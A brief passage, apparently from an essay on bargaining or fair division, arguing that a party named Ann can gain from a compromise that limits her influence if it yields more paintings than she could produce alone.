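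Excluding a party is easier to justify if no compromise could benefit both her and the others. But Ann can gain from a compromise that limits her influence, as long as she expects it to produce more paintings than she could alone.
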